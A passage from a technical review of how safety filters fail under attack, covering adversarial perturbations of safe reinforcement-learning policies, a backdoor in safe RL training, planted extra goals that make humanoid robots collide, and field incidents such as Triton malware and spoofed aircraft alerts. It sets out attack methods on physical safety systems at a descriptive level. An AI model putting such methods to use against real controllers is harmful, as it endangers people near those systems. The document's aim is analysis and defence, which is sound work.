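This appears to reverse Liu and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training works and regularisation doesn't. The attack budgets explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues trained their cars against changes of 0.05 and their drones against changes of 0.025. If the released policies used those settings, Fan's attacker had two to four times the budget used in training.

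The success of regularisation is harder to explain. On Car-Circle, Liu and colleagues attacked policies regularised with the maximum-violation attack at half this budget and still recorded about 91 violations. The released policy may be unusually robust, or the new attack may be ineffective against it. Giving the new attack the victim's gradients raised the score only from 0.8 to 7.5, but the obvious check is to run the older critic-based attacks on the same policy. Regularisation also reduced performance, with the clean reward on DroneRun falling from 1,137 to 553.

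Driving more slowly gave more consistent protection. On CarRun, policies from another training algorithm, FOCOPS, earned 7% to 15% less reward than the standard victim. Under attack, they had no violations at budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, they had between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard victim. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' data, the FOCOPS car earned 9% less reward and had 27 violations instead of 184. The algorithms differ in more than speed, so neither comparison isolates its effect, but both results would be expected if slower driving leaves a larger constraint margin.

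Fan and colleagues tampered with the recordings before release by adding noise or mixing in random behaviour. This usually weakened the attack on DroneCircle, but on DroneRun it made the attack 2.4 to 25 times as damaging at the two smaller budgets.

### What a violation score can hide

A crash can lower the total violation score, because an episode that ends early has fewer steps for violations. On DroneCircle, raising the attack budget from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the share of steps with a violation from 9% to 26%, and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. But the total score peaked at an intermediate budget, falling from 55 at 0.05 to 43 at 0.10. Fan and colleagues report the violation rate and the share of early endings alongside the total, which helps readers avoid mistaking a low total for a weak attack. Early crashes may also explain the low scores in Liu's Drone-Circle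 results, where reward collapsed.

The definition of a violation can leave out the worst outcome. On MetaDrive, only driving above 10 km/h counts as a violation. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode but are not counted, so a policy that crashed in every episode without exceeding 10 km/h would record no violations.

Budgets from different tasks are not comparable. Fan and colleagues apply them to raw observation coordinates, so a budget of 0.1 could allow a tiny change to one sensor reading and a large change to another.

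The four Bullet victims in the main comparison, one per task, are policies that Liu's group released with its earlier work. Fifty episodes with one policy show how much its results vary between episodes, but not how much retraining would change them. Reusing old policies makes results comparable between papers, but those results are weak evidence about controllers built with newer methods.

### Other attacks and certified defences

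Most of these attackers choose the perturbation at each step separately. *TCRL* (2026) instead trains policies against perturbations that are linked from one step to the next. Linked errors can all push in the same direction, as the worst forecast errors for the battery do, whereas independent errors partly cancel. According to the paper, the resulting policies stay safe under both kinds of perturbation.

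An attacker can also act before deployment. *PNAct* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on safe reinforcement learning in which the attacker adds training examples of commands to imitate and commands to avoid. The trained policy behaves normally until a chosen trigger state appears, then acts unsafely. Tests that never include that state won't reveal the backdoor, and sensor checks wouldn't either, because the readings are true.

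Certified defences aim to replace the search for attacks with a proof. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to enlarge the certified radius, the perturbation size up to which a guarantee holds. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) concerns guaranteed minimum performance under attack. A certificate of safety has to put an upper bound on the violation score, because a guarantee that reward won't fall below some level doesn't rule out the maximum-reward attack, which can raise reward and violations together.

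### What the attacks imply for a filter

Almost none of these victims had a safety filter, and none had a verified one. The closest was the MetaDrive victim, whose controller includes a speed filter after the policy. Fan and colleagues treat the filter as part of the controller under attack, and speeding still increased. They offer no proof for that filter, so the result doesn't contradict any theorem about verified filters.

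In Car-Run, a policy given false readings commanded too much speed almost all the time, and a filter would have to correct those commands. A filter with a true speed reading and working brakes could block every one of them. If the filter used the same false readings, its safety margin would have to be large enough to cover the error.

A designer can't use violation scores to decide how large that margin should be, because they count the steps spent outside the limit and don't measure how far outside the car went. A car that spends 250 steps one centimetre outside its boundary scores 250, while a car that goes ten metres past it and crashes may score 1. It would be more useful to measure the furthest distance past the limit at each budget.

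Testing a filtered policy also requires an attack designed for it. When a filter replaces many unsafe commands with the same safe one, small changes to the observation don't change the command the plant receives, so the gradient is zero. The battery's optimiser has the same effect at the charging limit. A gradient attack could then fail even if the system is unsafe. Some baselines on MetaDrive ignored the speed filter when computing their gradients, which may have made them look weaker there. A fair test would let the attacker search with the filter in the loop, using methods that don't depend on gradients, and would record how close the true state came to the limit.

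## Robot experiments: collisions with a working filter and truthful sensors

In the attack on humanoid robots by Bao and colleagues, the attacker only adds an ordinary request to the robot's tasks. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, this one doesn't depend on false observations.

Suppose the robot is in state $x_0$ and its task is to reach a goal $G_1$. The attacker looks for an extra goal $G'$ that meets three conditions:

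1. The robot can reach $G_1$ from $x_0$.
2. The robot can reach $G'$ from $x_0$.
3. The robot fails to reach $G_1$ if it goes to $G'$ first.

Failure means either a collision or a timeout, in which the robot gets stuck and never finishes. Unlike a collision, a timeout can occur without breaking any constraint, so it is closer to a cost attack.

The extra goal works because a humanoid can hold its hand in the same place with many arm postures, and its ability to dodge an obstacle depends on its posture and speed. The attacker can't set the joints directly, but the robot's controller moves them on the way to the goal.

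### How fast the filter makes the robot retreat

The barrier functions in earlier sections are positive inside the safe set. Bao and colleagues use a *safety index* $\phi$ with the opposite sign, so $\phi \le 0$ is safe. When the robot is too close to an obstacle, the filter requires $\phi$ to fall at a minimum rate $\bar D$, the *escape rate*:

$$\dot\phi \le -\bar D$$

The seven filters in the study differ mainly in how they set this rate.

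| Filter | Required escape rate | When the condition applies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set algorithm (SSA) | A constant, $\eta$ | $\phi \ge 0$ |
| Sublevel safe set (SSS) | $\lambda\phi$ | $\phi \ge 0$ |
| Control barrier function (CBF) | $\lambda\phi$ | Always |
| Relaxed SSA, SSS and CBF | As above, minus a shortfall | As above |
| Projected SSA | $\eta$, minus the smallest possible shortfall | $\phi \ge 0$ |

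With $\phi = -h$, the CBF row is the barrier condition from the earlier sections. A relaxed filter is allowed to fall short of the required rate, and a penalty weight determines how it trades that shortfall against distance from the nominal command. Chen, Sun and Liu (2025) proposed the projected version in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*. It first finds the smallest shortfall that makes the problem feasible, then finds the command nearest the nominal one. In their tests, plain SSA passed the nominal command unchecked whenever its own problem had no solution.

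### An escape rate that is too low or too high

Suppose an arm must stay 5 cm from an obstacle. Let $d$ be its distance and $v$ the speed at which it approaches. A filter that takes speed into account might use

$$\phi = 5\text{ cm} - d + kv, \qquad k = 0.1\text{ s}$$

If the arm decelerates at $a$, then $\dot\phi = v - ka$, so the filter requires $a \ge (\bar D + v)/k$. Even when the arm meets this condition, the distance can keep shrinking while $\phi$ falls, and the arm may hit the obstacle before it stops.

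Suppose the filter first acts when the arm is 4 cm from an obstacle and approaching at 1 m/s, while the nominal controller keeps pushing it forward. With a required rate of 0.5 m/s, the filter brakes at 15 m/s² at first and more gently as the arm slows. The arm needs 4.5 cm to stop, so it hits the obstacle. A rate of 0.8 m/s would stop it in 3.5 cm.

A higher rate demands more of the motors. Bao and colleagues define the *control authority* $C_\phi(x)$ as the fastest rate at which any allowed command can push $\phi$ down. The *drift* $L_f\phi(x)$ is the rate at which $\phi$ changes when the command is zero. The *feasibility margin* is then

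$$\gamma(x) = C_\phi(x) - \bar D - L_f\phi(x)$$

A single safety condition is feasible exactly when $\gamma$ is at least zero. In the example, the drift is the approach speed of 1 m/s. If the motors can decelerate the arm at up to 20 m/s², the control authority is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ m/s, so $\gamma = 1 - \bar D$.

| Required escape rate (m/s) | Initial deceleration needed (m/s²) | $\gamma$ (m/s) | Result |
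|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.5 | The arm hits the obstacle |
| 0.8 | 18 | 0.2 | The arm stops 0.5 cm short |
| 2 | 30 | −1 | No allowed command meets the condition |

Only rates between about 0.64 and 1 m/s keep the arm from hitting the obstacle. If the arm's posture limits deceleration to 15 m/s², any rate above 0.5 m/s is infeasible, so no fixed rate works. Yet braking at full power throughout would stop the arm in 3.3 cm.

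Projected SSA with a high $\eta$ would do that, because the strongest braking gives the smallest shortfall. So with one obstacle, an infeasible problem need not lead to a collision if the filter handles it sensibly. With several obstacles, reducing the shortfall for one may increase it for another.

The arm in this example is already far outside the safe set when the filter first acts, since $\phi$ is 11 cm. If the filter had acted as soon as $\phi$ reached zero, at a distance of 15 cm, the same motors could have kept the arm at least 5 cm away. The collision condition that Bao and colleagues derive in their appendix also applies only outside the safe set, because it requires $\phi$ to exceed the minimum separation when the filter engages.

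An inaccurate model can make a filter intervene this late. *SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the public testbed that the filters come from, and warns that they assume the robot reaches any commanded velocity immediately. Under that assumption, $\phi$ leaves out speed, and SSA does nothing until the arm is 5 cm away. At 1.5 m/s, the arm needs 5.6 cm to stop, even with full braking at 20 m/s².

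### One extra goal, two kinds of failure

In the case that Bao and colleagues examine most closely, an obstacle is in front of the robot's chest, and the right arm has to move from below the obstacle to the robot's left. The robot can do this without a collision, but if it first reaches for a point to the right of the obstacle, the arm comes back too fast. SSA commands the arm away, but momentum carries it into the obstacle.

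In repeat runs with higher values of $\eta$, the attack stopped working, then worked again at still higher values. At $\eta = 20$, the body part nearest the obstacle changed during the movement, for example between the wrist and the elbow. At some points the nearest part had too little control authority to meet the required rate.

A simplified arm with only a shoulder joint shows why the body part matters. If the shoulder can turn at 1 radian per second, it can move a wrist 60 cm away at 0.6 m/s but an elbow 30 cm away at only 0.3 m/s. The wrist can therefore meet a required escape rate of 0.5 m/s, but the elbow cannot.

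For this extra goal, only a narrow range of $\eta$ prevents the collision. Bao and colleagues expect the range to differ for other goals, tasks and obstacles, and they suspect that in some settings no value of $\eta$ blocks every harmful goal. Their plot covers one goal, so the second claim is still a conjecture.

### From one obstacle to 40 scenes

To find out whether any attack exists against each of the seven filters, Bao and colleagues searched for an extra goal and an obstacle position together. They found a working combination for each one. Because they could put the obstacle wherever it did the most harm, the result is only weak evidence of what an attacker could do in a room they can't change.

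Some of the unattacked runs also seem to have been near misses. The results list minimum distances in the original task from 0.0187 to 0.2729, labelled as centimetres. Metres are more plausible, and would mean the robot came within 2.5 cm of the obstacle with three of the seven filters. Chen and colleagues required a 5 cm separation in tasks from the same testbed. If that limit applied here, the runs with those three filters violated it even without the attack.

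For the hardware test, Bao and colleagues randomly chose one attack per filter from scenes with a fixed obstacle and only upper-body movement. They rebuilt each scene around a Unitree G1, and the same kind of failure occurred on the real robot every time. They tested so few scenes partly because a collision could wreck the $50,000 robot. The G1 worked from true data, unlike the small track robot in the previous section, whose attacker altered the policy's inputs.

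The last experiment measured how easily a program can find harmful goals. The program tested candidate goals in a simulator and concentrated later trials around the ones that scored worst for safety. Each search had 125 trials and took about an hour on average. The guided search caused a failure in 65.5% of its trials, compared with 35.2% for random goals.

The paper is inconsistent about these results. According to the abstract, there were three times as many attacks as with the random baseline, but the counts are 3,277 and 1,760, and the main text correctly gives the ratio as 1.86. There are also 35 scenes in the text, five for each filter, but 40 in the results table. The percentages match 40 scenes, since the same counts with 35 would give 74.9% and 40.2%.

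Bao and colleagues kept only scenes where a planted goal had already caused a failure, so neither percentage estimates how often an extra request would cause one in an ordinary room. They say they don't know how common such scenes are. Both percentages also count timeouts as well as collisions, so the share of trials that ended in physical contact could be much lower.

The result for random goals is the more worrying of the two. At a failure rate of 35.2%, an attacker who rehearsed ten random goals would have a 99% chance of finding a harmful one, so an attacker who needs only one would gain little from the guided search. An ordinary user could also cause the failure by accident. However, the rate varies between scenes. In one, the guided search found only 21 harmful goals in 125 trials.

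Even an attacker who knows the filter and the room needs the robot's scheduler to put the extra request before the original task. Bao and colleagues assume this happens and don't study how to cause it. They also leave out errors in the robot's own perception, which could make a rehearsed attack fail. According to their ethics statement, manufacturers have not yet built the tested filters into the default configurations of humanoid robots.

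### Crowding, noise and delay

Filters from the same testbed also fail when nobody chooses the goals maliciously. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) simulated a G1 that had to reach a goal among fixed obstacles. The violation scores in the table count the time steps in which the robot overlapped an obstacle.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
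|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |

The last two filters don't solve an optimisation problem. The potential field method pushes the robot away from an obstacle when it gets too close, and the sliding mode method corrects the command only for the worst violation.

With five obstacles, every filter except SSA avoided collisions, but with 15, none did. Three of the five filters did better with 30 obstacles than with 15, however. Ghosh and colleagues ran few simulations because each took hours, so the placement of the obstacles may have mattered as much as their number. All five filters also left the arms further from their goals in the densest scene than in the sparsest. For CBF, the average final distance rose from 0.046 to 0.091.

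In separate tests, they added random errors to the distances that the filters received, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.10. If these are metres and the required separation is again 5 cm, the largest standard deviation is twice the required separation. The potential field method got much worse at low and medium noise, while CBF and SSS changed relatively little. The ranking changed when the filters received obstacle data up to ten steps late. The potential field method then had the fewest collision steps, and SSA had the most at the longest delay.

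The noise in these tests is random, so none of them is a worst-case attack, despite the paper's title. Random noise was usually a weak attack in the reinforcement learning experiments. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers a single benchmark task. The software repeatedly reported that it had found no solution, which suggests that the filters' problems became infeasible, but Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

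### The theorem and its premises

These collisions are consistent with the barrier theorem. They show that the filters, as configured, did not meet its premises. An arm that is already moving too fast when the filter engages has started outside the safe set, or moves in a way that the model leaves out, or both. An arm whose motors can't deliver the required rate has no allowed command that meets the condition, like the heavy cart when it ran out of braking power.

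Some of the filters' developers had already said that the constraints might not always hold. Chen and colleagues write that all the constraints hold if the filter's problem has a solution at all times. They consider this unattainable for a humanoid in clutter, where more than 200 constraints may apply. For example, a wrist between two close shelves may have to move away from both at once. No command can do that, although the arm could leave safely by sliding out parallel to the shelves. Projected SSA therefore minimizes the violation and does not guarantee safety.

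When Sun and colleagues tested five filters in their testbed with 50 moving obstacles and no attacker, the robot reached its goal without a collision in only 47% to 85% of runs.

Bao and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that an adversary can always steer the robot into an infeasible state if the filter accounts for only the present, because they say elsewhere in the paper that many scenes have no successful attack.

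### Would a checked braking plan have refused the approach?

A filter with a checked backup trajectory would probably have prevented the collision in the arm example. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes such a filter for robot arms. Like gatekeeper, it allows a step only if it has checked an escape plan, in this case braking to a stop. The check covers everywhere the robot and any person nearby could be until the robot stops. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) describes an earlier version.

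The arm in the example approaches at 1 m/s and can brake at 20 m/s², so it needs 2.5 cm to stop. To keep the arm 5 cm from the obstacle, this kind of filter would start braking when the arm is 7.5 cm away. The filter has no escape rate to tune, but it needs an accurate model of the brakes.

The attack could still cause a timeout, which Bao and colleagues would count as a success. The arm would stop safely beside the obstacle, but the nominal controller would keep commanding the step that the filter rejects, so the robot would never finish its task.

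The check also slows the robot down around people. The filter has to allow for a person moving any body part at up to, say, 1.6 m/s, so a robot arm that needs 0.3 seconds to stop must leave 48 cm for that movement. Thumm and colleagues recover some speed by allowing gentle contact. The robot arm may touch a person if its kinetic energy is below an injury threshold, which is lower when the arm could clamp the person against something. They assume that measurements of the person's position have bounded error and delay.

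Stopping is harder for a robot on two legs. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a walking humanoid falls if its power is cut and can fall if it stops too abruptly. Their G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill. They put the worst-case response, including detection and communication, at about 1.1 seconds. That total appears to include 39 milliseconds for the wireless link. With the configured maximum of 192 milliseconds, it would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

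A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds, more than the 1.5-metre width of the test cell. Ding and colleagues cut the robot's communication in 12 trials, and the robot reached a stable stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but no standard yet exists for certifying such a stop.

Several groups are training neural networks to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a fixed fallback controller will bring a G1 humanoid to a stable stance without a fall or collision. The monitor triggers the fallback if the estimate drops below a threshold.

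The robot is too complex for an exact calculation, so the monitor is trained on simulated stops. Its accuracy is therefore statistical and applies only to states the robot normally visits in a known task and environment. An attacker's extra goal could take the robot into states that were rare or absent in training, where the monitor's estimate is least reliable.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) also covers the case in which no safe stop is left. The robot tries to stop only if two learned estimates both indicate that it can. Otherwise, it switches to a controller that damps its joints as it falls. This may reduce the damage, but a falling humanoid can still injure someone.

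### Blocking, resetting and rehearsing

The most practical mitigation that Bao and colleagues propose is to stop users from inserting requests into tasks the robot has already scheduled. This blocks the attack as they define it but makes the robot less efficient, because it can't combine nearby errands. An attacker could still submit a request before the victim's task is scheduled. Bao and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the attacker can't predict future tasks, but hospital medication rounds follow a timetable, and about a third of random goals caused failures in the vulnerable scenes.

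They also suggest choosing the escape rate separately for each task and environment, or adjusting it while the robot moves. No general method exists for finding the right values. A value that works when the wrist is closest to the obstacle may be wrong a moment later, when the elbow is closest.

Another proposal is a monitor that halts the robot when it collides. This could limit further damage, but the monitor acts only after contact, and halting could make the robot fall. Bao and colleagues conclude that a full solution needs a predictive filter whose optimization problem stays feasible, which is still an open problem for humanoids.

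The definition of the attack suggests a less demanding defence, which Bao and colleagues did not test. Since the robot can complete the original task from $x_0$, it could return to that state after every errand, provided the route back is safe. This would add travel time to every errand, including harmless ones.

The operator could also test requests in simulation, as the attacker does. Each trial in the search took about half a minute, so the robot could simulate the full sequence of tasks before accepting a new one. If the simulation ended in a collision or a timeout, the scheduler could change the order or refuse the request. The test would be only as good as the simulator and its map of the room, and it wouldn't account for a person who walked in afterwards.

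## Records from deployed systems: safety layers attacked or misled in the field

Real plants and aircraft mostly rely on safety layers simpler than the filters in earlier sections. A refinery has computers that shut the process down, an airliner has a device that signals the pilot to climb or descend, and a substation has relays that disconnect faulty equipment. None of these corrects individual commands, but they depend on many of the same assumptions as a proven filter, so incidents in the field are evidence of which assumptions fail in practice. In four cases, official accounts give enough detail to tell what failed.

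| Case | Assumption that failed | Harm | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton malware, petrochemical plant, 2017 | Intact filter | Two emergency shutdowns | Sabotage, alleged in a US indictment |
| False collision alerts, Washington, March 2025 | True measurements | Three aborted landings | Apparently none |
| False terrain warnings, several regions, since 2022 | True measurements | Extra workload, and pilots who distrust the warnings | Deliberate interference, usually aimed at drones and missiles |
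| Energy sites in Poland, December 2025 | Intact filter and intact actuators | Damaged equipment, lost monitoring and control | Destruction, according to Poland's national response team |

### Triton: malware in a plant's shutdown system

Triton targeted a *safety instrumented system*, a set of computers that shuts a plant down in an emergency. The plant was a Saudi petrochemical refinery, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). Dark Reading reported that the safety system monitored burners and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions and released toxic gas.

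The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a notice to industry, reports that attackers used the malware against the plant's safety controllers in June 2017 and again in August. The malware gave them complete remote control of the safety system, but it contained bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators looking into the shutdown then found the malware.

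In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the US Department of Justice alleges that an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute and his co-conspirators designed the Triton malware to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal. When he deployed it, it caused two emergency shutdowns instead. These allegations come from an indictment, but the US government has also publicly attributed the malware to the institute.

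If the prosecutors are right, the attackers meant to make a constraint violation possible but instead caused a shutdown and its operating cost. This was partly due to the plant's design, which made a fault in the safety controllers shut the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected. It was also partly luck, because without the bugs the controllers might have appeared healthy until they were needed. The intrusion seems to have continued after the first attempt, since the attackers were able to try again two months later.

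A barrier proof would not have prevented this, because it applies to a particular program and the attackers had changed the program in the controllers' memory. Most attacks in earlier sections leave the filter running as designed. The closest parallel is the barrier network with tampered weights, but an attacker with full control of the safety system doesn't need to exploit rounding errors.

Much of the FBI's advice therefore concerns access to the controllers. It recommends isolated networks, locked cabinets and one-way links for any data that leaves the safety system. It also recommends an alarm that alerts operators whenever a controller's physical key is in the position that allows reprogramming. The key is useful because an attacker on the network can't turn it, just as they can't change the fuse that limits a hijacked motor. The manufacturer fixed the vulnerability in June 2018, but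 the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use.

After the August shutdown, the attackers broke into a file server again to collect information on how the plant had responded. An operator who investigates an intervention should assume that the attacker may read the findings.

### Can false data mislead a certified layer?

Airliners around the world carry TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If it calculates that two aircraft are getting dangerously close, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilot to climb or descend. Aviation authorities certify the equipment, but that doesn't guarantee that the signals it receives are accurate. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, use unauthenticated radio channels, so a receiver has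 no built-in way to confirm who sent a message.

In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, an advisory on two vulnerabilities in the system. The first allows an attacker to make fake aircraft appear on the display and possibly trigger unnecessary resolution advisories. The second allows an attacker to switch resolution advisories off by imitating a ground station. Upgrading to ACAS X or a newer transponder fully fixes the second vulnerability, but CISA listed no fix for the first.

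CISA considered both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory because they require very specific conditions, and it knew of no public case. In simulations reported in the survey, which used standard ACAS X software and real traffic data, false inputs could trigger unnecessary advisories in about 44% of encounters, and in nearly 79% between 2,350 and 13,300 feet above the ground. These results are compatible with CISA's judgement, because the simulations show what the software does once false data arrive, while CISA also considered how hard it is to deliver such data to a real aircraft.

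### What the false alerts near Washington cost

In March 2025, aircraft approaching Reagan Washington National Airport received false collision alerts without any known attack. A U.S. House of Representatives letter (2025) from Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on two committees, cites a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefing on the incident. The aircraft's collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued ten incorrect resolution advisories to commercial and Coast Guard aircraft, and three aircraft broke off their landings. The FAA used radio spectrum analysis to trace the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. According to the FAA, the Secret Service had operated the system outside the agreed limits without notifying the FAA.

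Other accounts differ on the details. In *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters that Senator Ted Cruz blamed tests by the Secret Service and the Navy and said the interference had affected at least a dozen flights on 1 March. When Cruz asked the acting head of the FAA whether his account was accurate, the official replied, "Yes, sir, that is correct", according to FlightGlobal. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. In mid-April, Larsen and Thompson were still asking which system had caused the alerts and whether it was being tested or responding to a real drone.

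It is therefore clearer what caused the alerts than who was responsible. Nobody in these accounts suggests that the interference was meant to trigger the alerts, and Fortune (2025) reported that Cruz called it inadvertent.

The measurable harm was operating cost. An aircraft that breaks off a landing has to fly another approach, which uses fuel and delays the flights behind it. But an unnecessary intervention can also affect safety. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) explains that air traffic controllers must let an aircraft follow a resolution advisory until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. A false advisory thus takes an aircraft off its planned path and temporarily overrides the controller who is keeping it away from other traffic. If the aircraft that TCAS detected doesn't exist, the new path may be no better than the old one. Larsen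 and Thompson wrote that the alerts confused crews in some of the country's most complex airspace.

### When crews stop believing the warning

Airliners also have a terrain warning system, which uses the aircraft's position to look ahead for high ground. Military forces that broadcast false GPS signals, mainly to mislead drones and missiles, can make it issue a "pull up" warning at a safe altitude. The pilot can then either ignore the warning or carry out a mandatory evasive manoeuvre, according to *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, an FAA briefing (Clausnitzer, 2024). The warnings may repeat, and some systems continue to give them after the aircraft has left the area.

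A false position can also prevent a warning that the crew needs. IATA, the airline association, lists both false and missing "pull up" warnings as possible effects in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026).

Repeated false warnings may also lead people to overrule a safety layer when it is right. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, quotes a commercial pilot who said that crews sometimes have to silence the terrain alarms with a switch. The head of the international pilots' federation fears that pilots will stop trusting critical systems, and the FAA warned in its 2026 guide that lost trust can be difficult to regain. The barrier theorem requires the controller to carry out a safe command every time, and a person who overrules a correct intervention violates that requirement.

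False terrain warnings caused by GPS interference could plausibly lead pilots to ignore a true one, but evidence of accidents is limited. Hunt describes the Azerbaijan Airlines flight that crashed in December 2024, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. According to Kazakhstan's preliminary report, the crew lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings near Grozny, where they twice failed to land in fog. Russia's president later said that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. A researcher who tracks GPS interference told Hunt that the interference had prevented the landing but wasn't the primary cause of the crash. The case shows how interference can contribute to a disaster, but it isn't evidence that pilots ignored a true terrain warning.

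### Poland: production continued while equipment failed

In Poland on 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, describes the aim as purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson. There is no equally strong official finding on intent for the Washington alerts.

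Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland's energy infrastructure* describes how attackers damaged control equipment and disabled *protection relays*, which disconnect equipment when they detect an electrical fault. Electricity and heat supplies continued. According to a CISA alert on the same attack, quoted by CyberScoop, the renewable sites kept producing electricity, but the grid operator could no longer monitor or control them as intended.

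Continued production doesn't show that the sites were safe. If a wind farm kept generating with its relays disabled, it was running normally without a working safety layer, much the same condition that Triton's developers allegedly wanted for the refinery. A fault during that time could have damaged equipment that the relays would otherwise have protected. The known harm is the loss of equipment, monitoring and control. Disabled relays don't by themselves show that any limit was violated, so it remains uncertain how much their loss affected the outcome.

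### Why the record is thin

Disclosure of these attacks is slow. In August 2026, more than seven months after the Polish attacks, CERT Polska (2026) revealed that attackers had also hit a second heat and power plant in December 2025. The investigation had taken over three months. US prosecutors unsealed their charges in the Triton case more than four years after the shutdowns, and neither they nor the FBI named the plant.

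The incidents that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Triton was discovered because it malfunctioned and shut the plant down. Malware that worked as intended would have given investigators less reason to look. A single false collision alert at a quiet airport might be dismissed as a technical glitch. The series of alerts at Washington prompted the FAA to analyse the spectrum, but it came a month after a fatal collision there. CISA says it has received no report of an attack on TCAS, but attacks may have gone unrecognised or unreported.

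Even a complete list of incidents would not give a success rate without the number of attempts. GPS interference comes closest to having a usable denominator, because airlines can record it automatically. IATA counted about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in roughly 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The annual rate rose from 28 to 57 per 1,000 flights over that period, though the last figure is provisional. One flight can lose the signal several times, so these rates do not show the share of flights affected.

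Automatic recording gives a much higher rate of GPS problems than incident reports do. Clausnitzer gives about 150,000 recorded GPS losses in 5 million flights for the year to June 2023, or 30 per 1,000. The highest rate of outages and false signals in the European incident reports she cites is 1,225 per million flights, or about 1.2 per 1,000. The two figures cover different airlines and airspace, so the ratio of 25 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that crews don't report most events. Neither figure includes false terrain warnings. IATA is still developing a measure of false GPS signals, and an analysis of the terrain warnings they cause has only been proposed.

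Mathematically verified filters have almost no field record. None of the four cases involves a robot or a road vehicle, and none of the official accounts describes a safety layer with a barrier proof. Even the humanoid filters from the previous section are not yet standard equipment. Because so few verified filters are in service, the lack of a known attack on one is very weak evidence that they resist attack.
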